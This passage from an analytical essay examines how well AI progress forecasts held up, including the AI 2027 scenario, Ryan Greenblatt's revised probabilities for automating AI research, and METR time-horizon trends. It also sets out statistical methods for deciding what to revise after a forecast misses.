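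The scenario was much more accurate on some subjects than on others. Its chapter for early 2026, about the automation of coding, matched events closely. In its chapter for mid-2026, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the group suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

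The group had also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025, and began grading public and internal uplift separately. It had also lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, which made progress on that measure look slower. In April it had put the overall pace at about 65%. The rise since then therefore reflects both new events and changes in grading, and grading the same list of predictions at both dates would separate the two. A scenario also has no intervals, so even a perfect grade would not show that its authors' stated probabilities are well calibrated.

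#### Greenblatt's two revisions

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a 25% probability to full automation of AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, but he thought a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3 might account for the speed-up. He expected doublings of around 170 days for the next two years.

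Starting from GPT-5's horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, that pace gives about 6 hours in February 2026 and 9 hours in May. METR measured 12 hours in February and at least 16 in May. He had also given about a 25% chance that AI systems would be 80% reliable on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require the horizon to double every 96 days. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024.

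Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) then raised the probability to just under 30% by the end of 2028. Part of the rise comes from a change of definition, because the new figure is for the point at which a company would rather dismiss everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI tools of 2020. The estimate for full automation was about 26%, almost the same as the original estimate.

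Greenblatt identified a specific mistake in his expectations for software jobs that need few new ideas and are cheap and easy to check. He had expected horizons on these jobs to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but by April he thought the factor was around 20 and possibly over 100. He says he had not properly allowed for how much easy checking helps, both when companies train AI systems on such jobs and when the systems do them. A system can write its own tests for a job and keep improving its work until it passes them.

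His new forecasts include a horizon of years to decades on such jobs by the end of 2026. That deadline, like those for the survey panel and the METR researcher, falls after METR's November update. In that update, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so people may disagree about how to score these forecasts.

### What to change after a miss

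When a trend forecast misses, the forecaster can assume more noise, let the growth rate change, or revise the measurement model. These responses to the same miss lead to very different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* points out that two years of 3.5-month doublings produce horizons about ten times as long as two years of 7-month doublings.

If the forecast assumed too little noise, later results should scatter on both sides of the old line. If progress made a one-time jump, they should stay above the line by a constant amount. If the growth rate rose, the gap should keep widening. The gap above METR's trend grew from 1.1 doublings for Opus 4.5 to 1.9 for Opus 4.6, which suggests a higher growth rate. But measurement error in the two results gives this change of 0.8 a standard error of about 1.1, so these two results alone are not enough to rule out a one-time jump, or even noise.

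In a third result, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, while the old trend predicted 4.3 hours by May 2026. With the wider error budget, the old trend gives a result that high a probability of about 2%. With the 131-day doubling time that METR published before testing Mythos Preview, the probability is about 24%. The result is therefore about 12 times as likely under the faster rate as under the old rate with noise. If noisy task lengths mean that 16 hours is really 11, the ratio falls to about 6.5. Both calculations depend on the assumed scatter and start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so any error in its horizon affects both.

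If the error is instead in the measurement model, forecasts should miss when the test suite changes or when systems approach its longest tasks, and retesting older systems should reproduce part of the miss. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 and the other to 4.5, after the project added new models and switched to METR's enlarged suite. By Costa's ratio of 1.21 between doubling times on the old and new suites, 5.5 months on the old suite becomes about 4.5 on the new one without any change in the AI systems. The switch could therefore account for all of the revision to 4.5 and most of the revision to 4, although the ratio is uncertain.

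Sometimes a forecast is right about its indicator but readers apply it to something else. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. He finds that the 80% horizon on this work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would suggest, and that the gap is widening. Greenblatt had judged in April that horizons on companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap was not growing quickly.

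If Naam is right, AI performance on benchmark tasks and on real work is improving at different rates, so a forecaster interested in real work would need to estimate a separate growth rate for it rather than widen the interval around METR's trend. But four months at one company is a short record, and a change in the mix of tasks could produce the same pattern.

#### Fitting the last surprise

A forecaster can always find a change that would have eliminated the latest miss. In the bottom row of the backtest table, that change is a spread of 1.56 doublings, chosen because it gives the best score. With that spread, the forecast for a year ahead would have ranged from 23 minutes to 26 hours. The choice is based on two results that share a starting point, so it needs testing on other periods before anyone uses it for new forecasts.

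False alarms are also a problem when looking for changes in the growth rate. Ho and colleagues simulated scores with no acceleration and then searched them for a doubling of the growth rate. Their method found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. In simulations with a real doubling and moderate noise, the method usually took two or three months to detect it. If the method catches 95% of real doublings and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that one has happened, an alarm raises that probability only to 38%, because an alarm is $0.95/0.38 = 2.5$ times as likely with a real doubling as without one.

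A forecaster's revisions can also reveal overreaction to news. If her probabilities are coherent, the squares of her changes should on average add up to the fall in $p(1-p)$, which measures the uncertainty remaining when her probability is $p$. Greenblatt's moves from 25% to 15% to 26% give a sum of 0.022, while $p(1-p)$ rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. Two moves on one question are too few to show that he overreacted, but the same comparison over dozens of questions would show whether a forecaster tends to.

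It is safer to decide what each explanation predicts before the next result arrives. The forecaster keeps the old model alongside the revised ones, scores them all on the same new systems, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. She should also retest some older systems whenever the test suite changes, because otherwise she may not be able to tell whether a forecast missed because of the new suite or because the growth rate changed.
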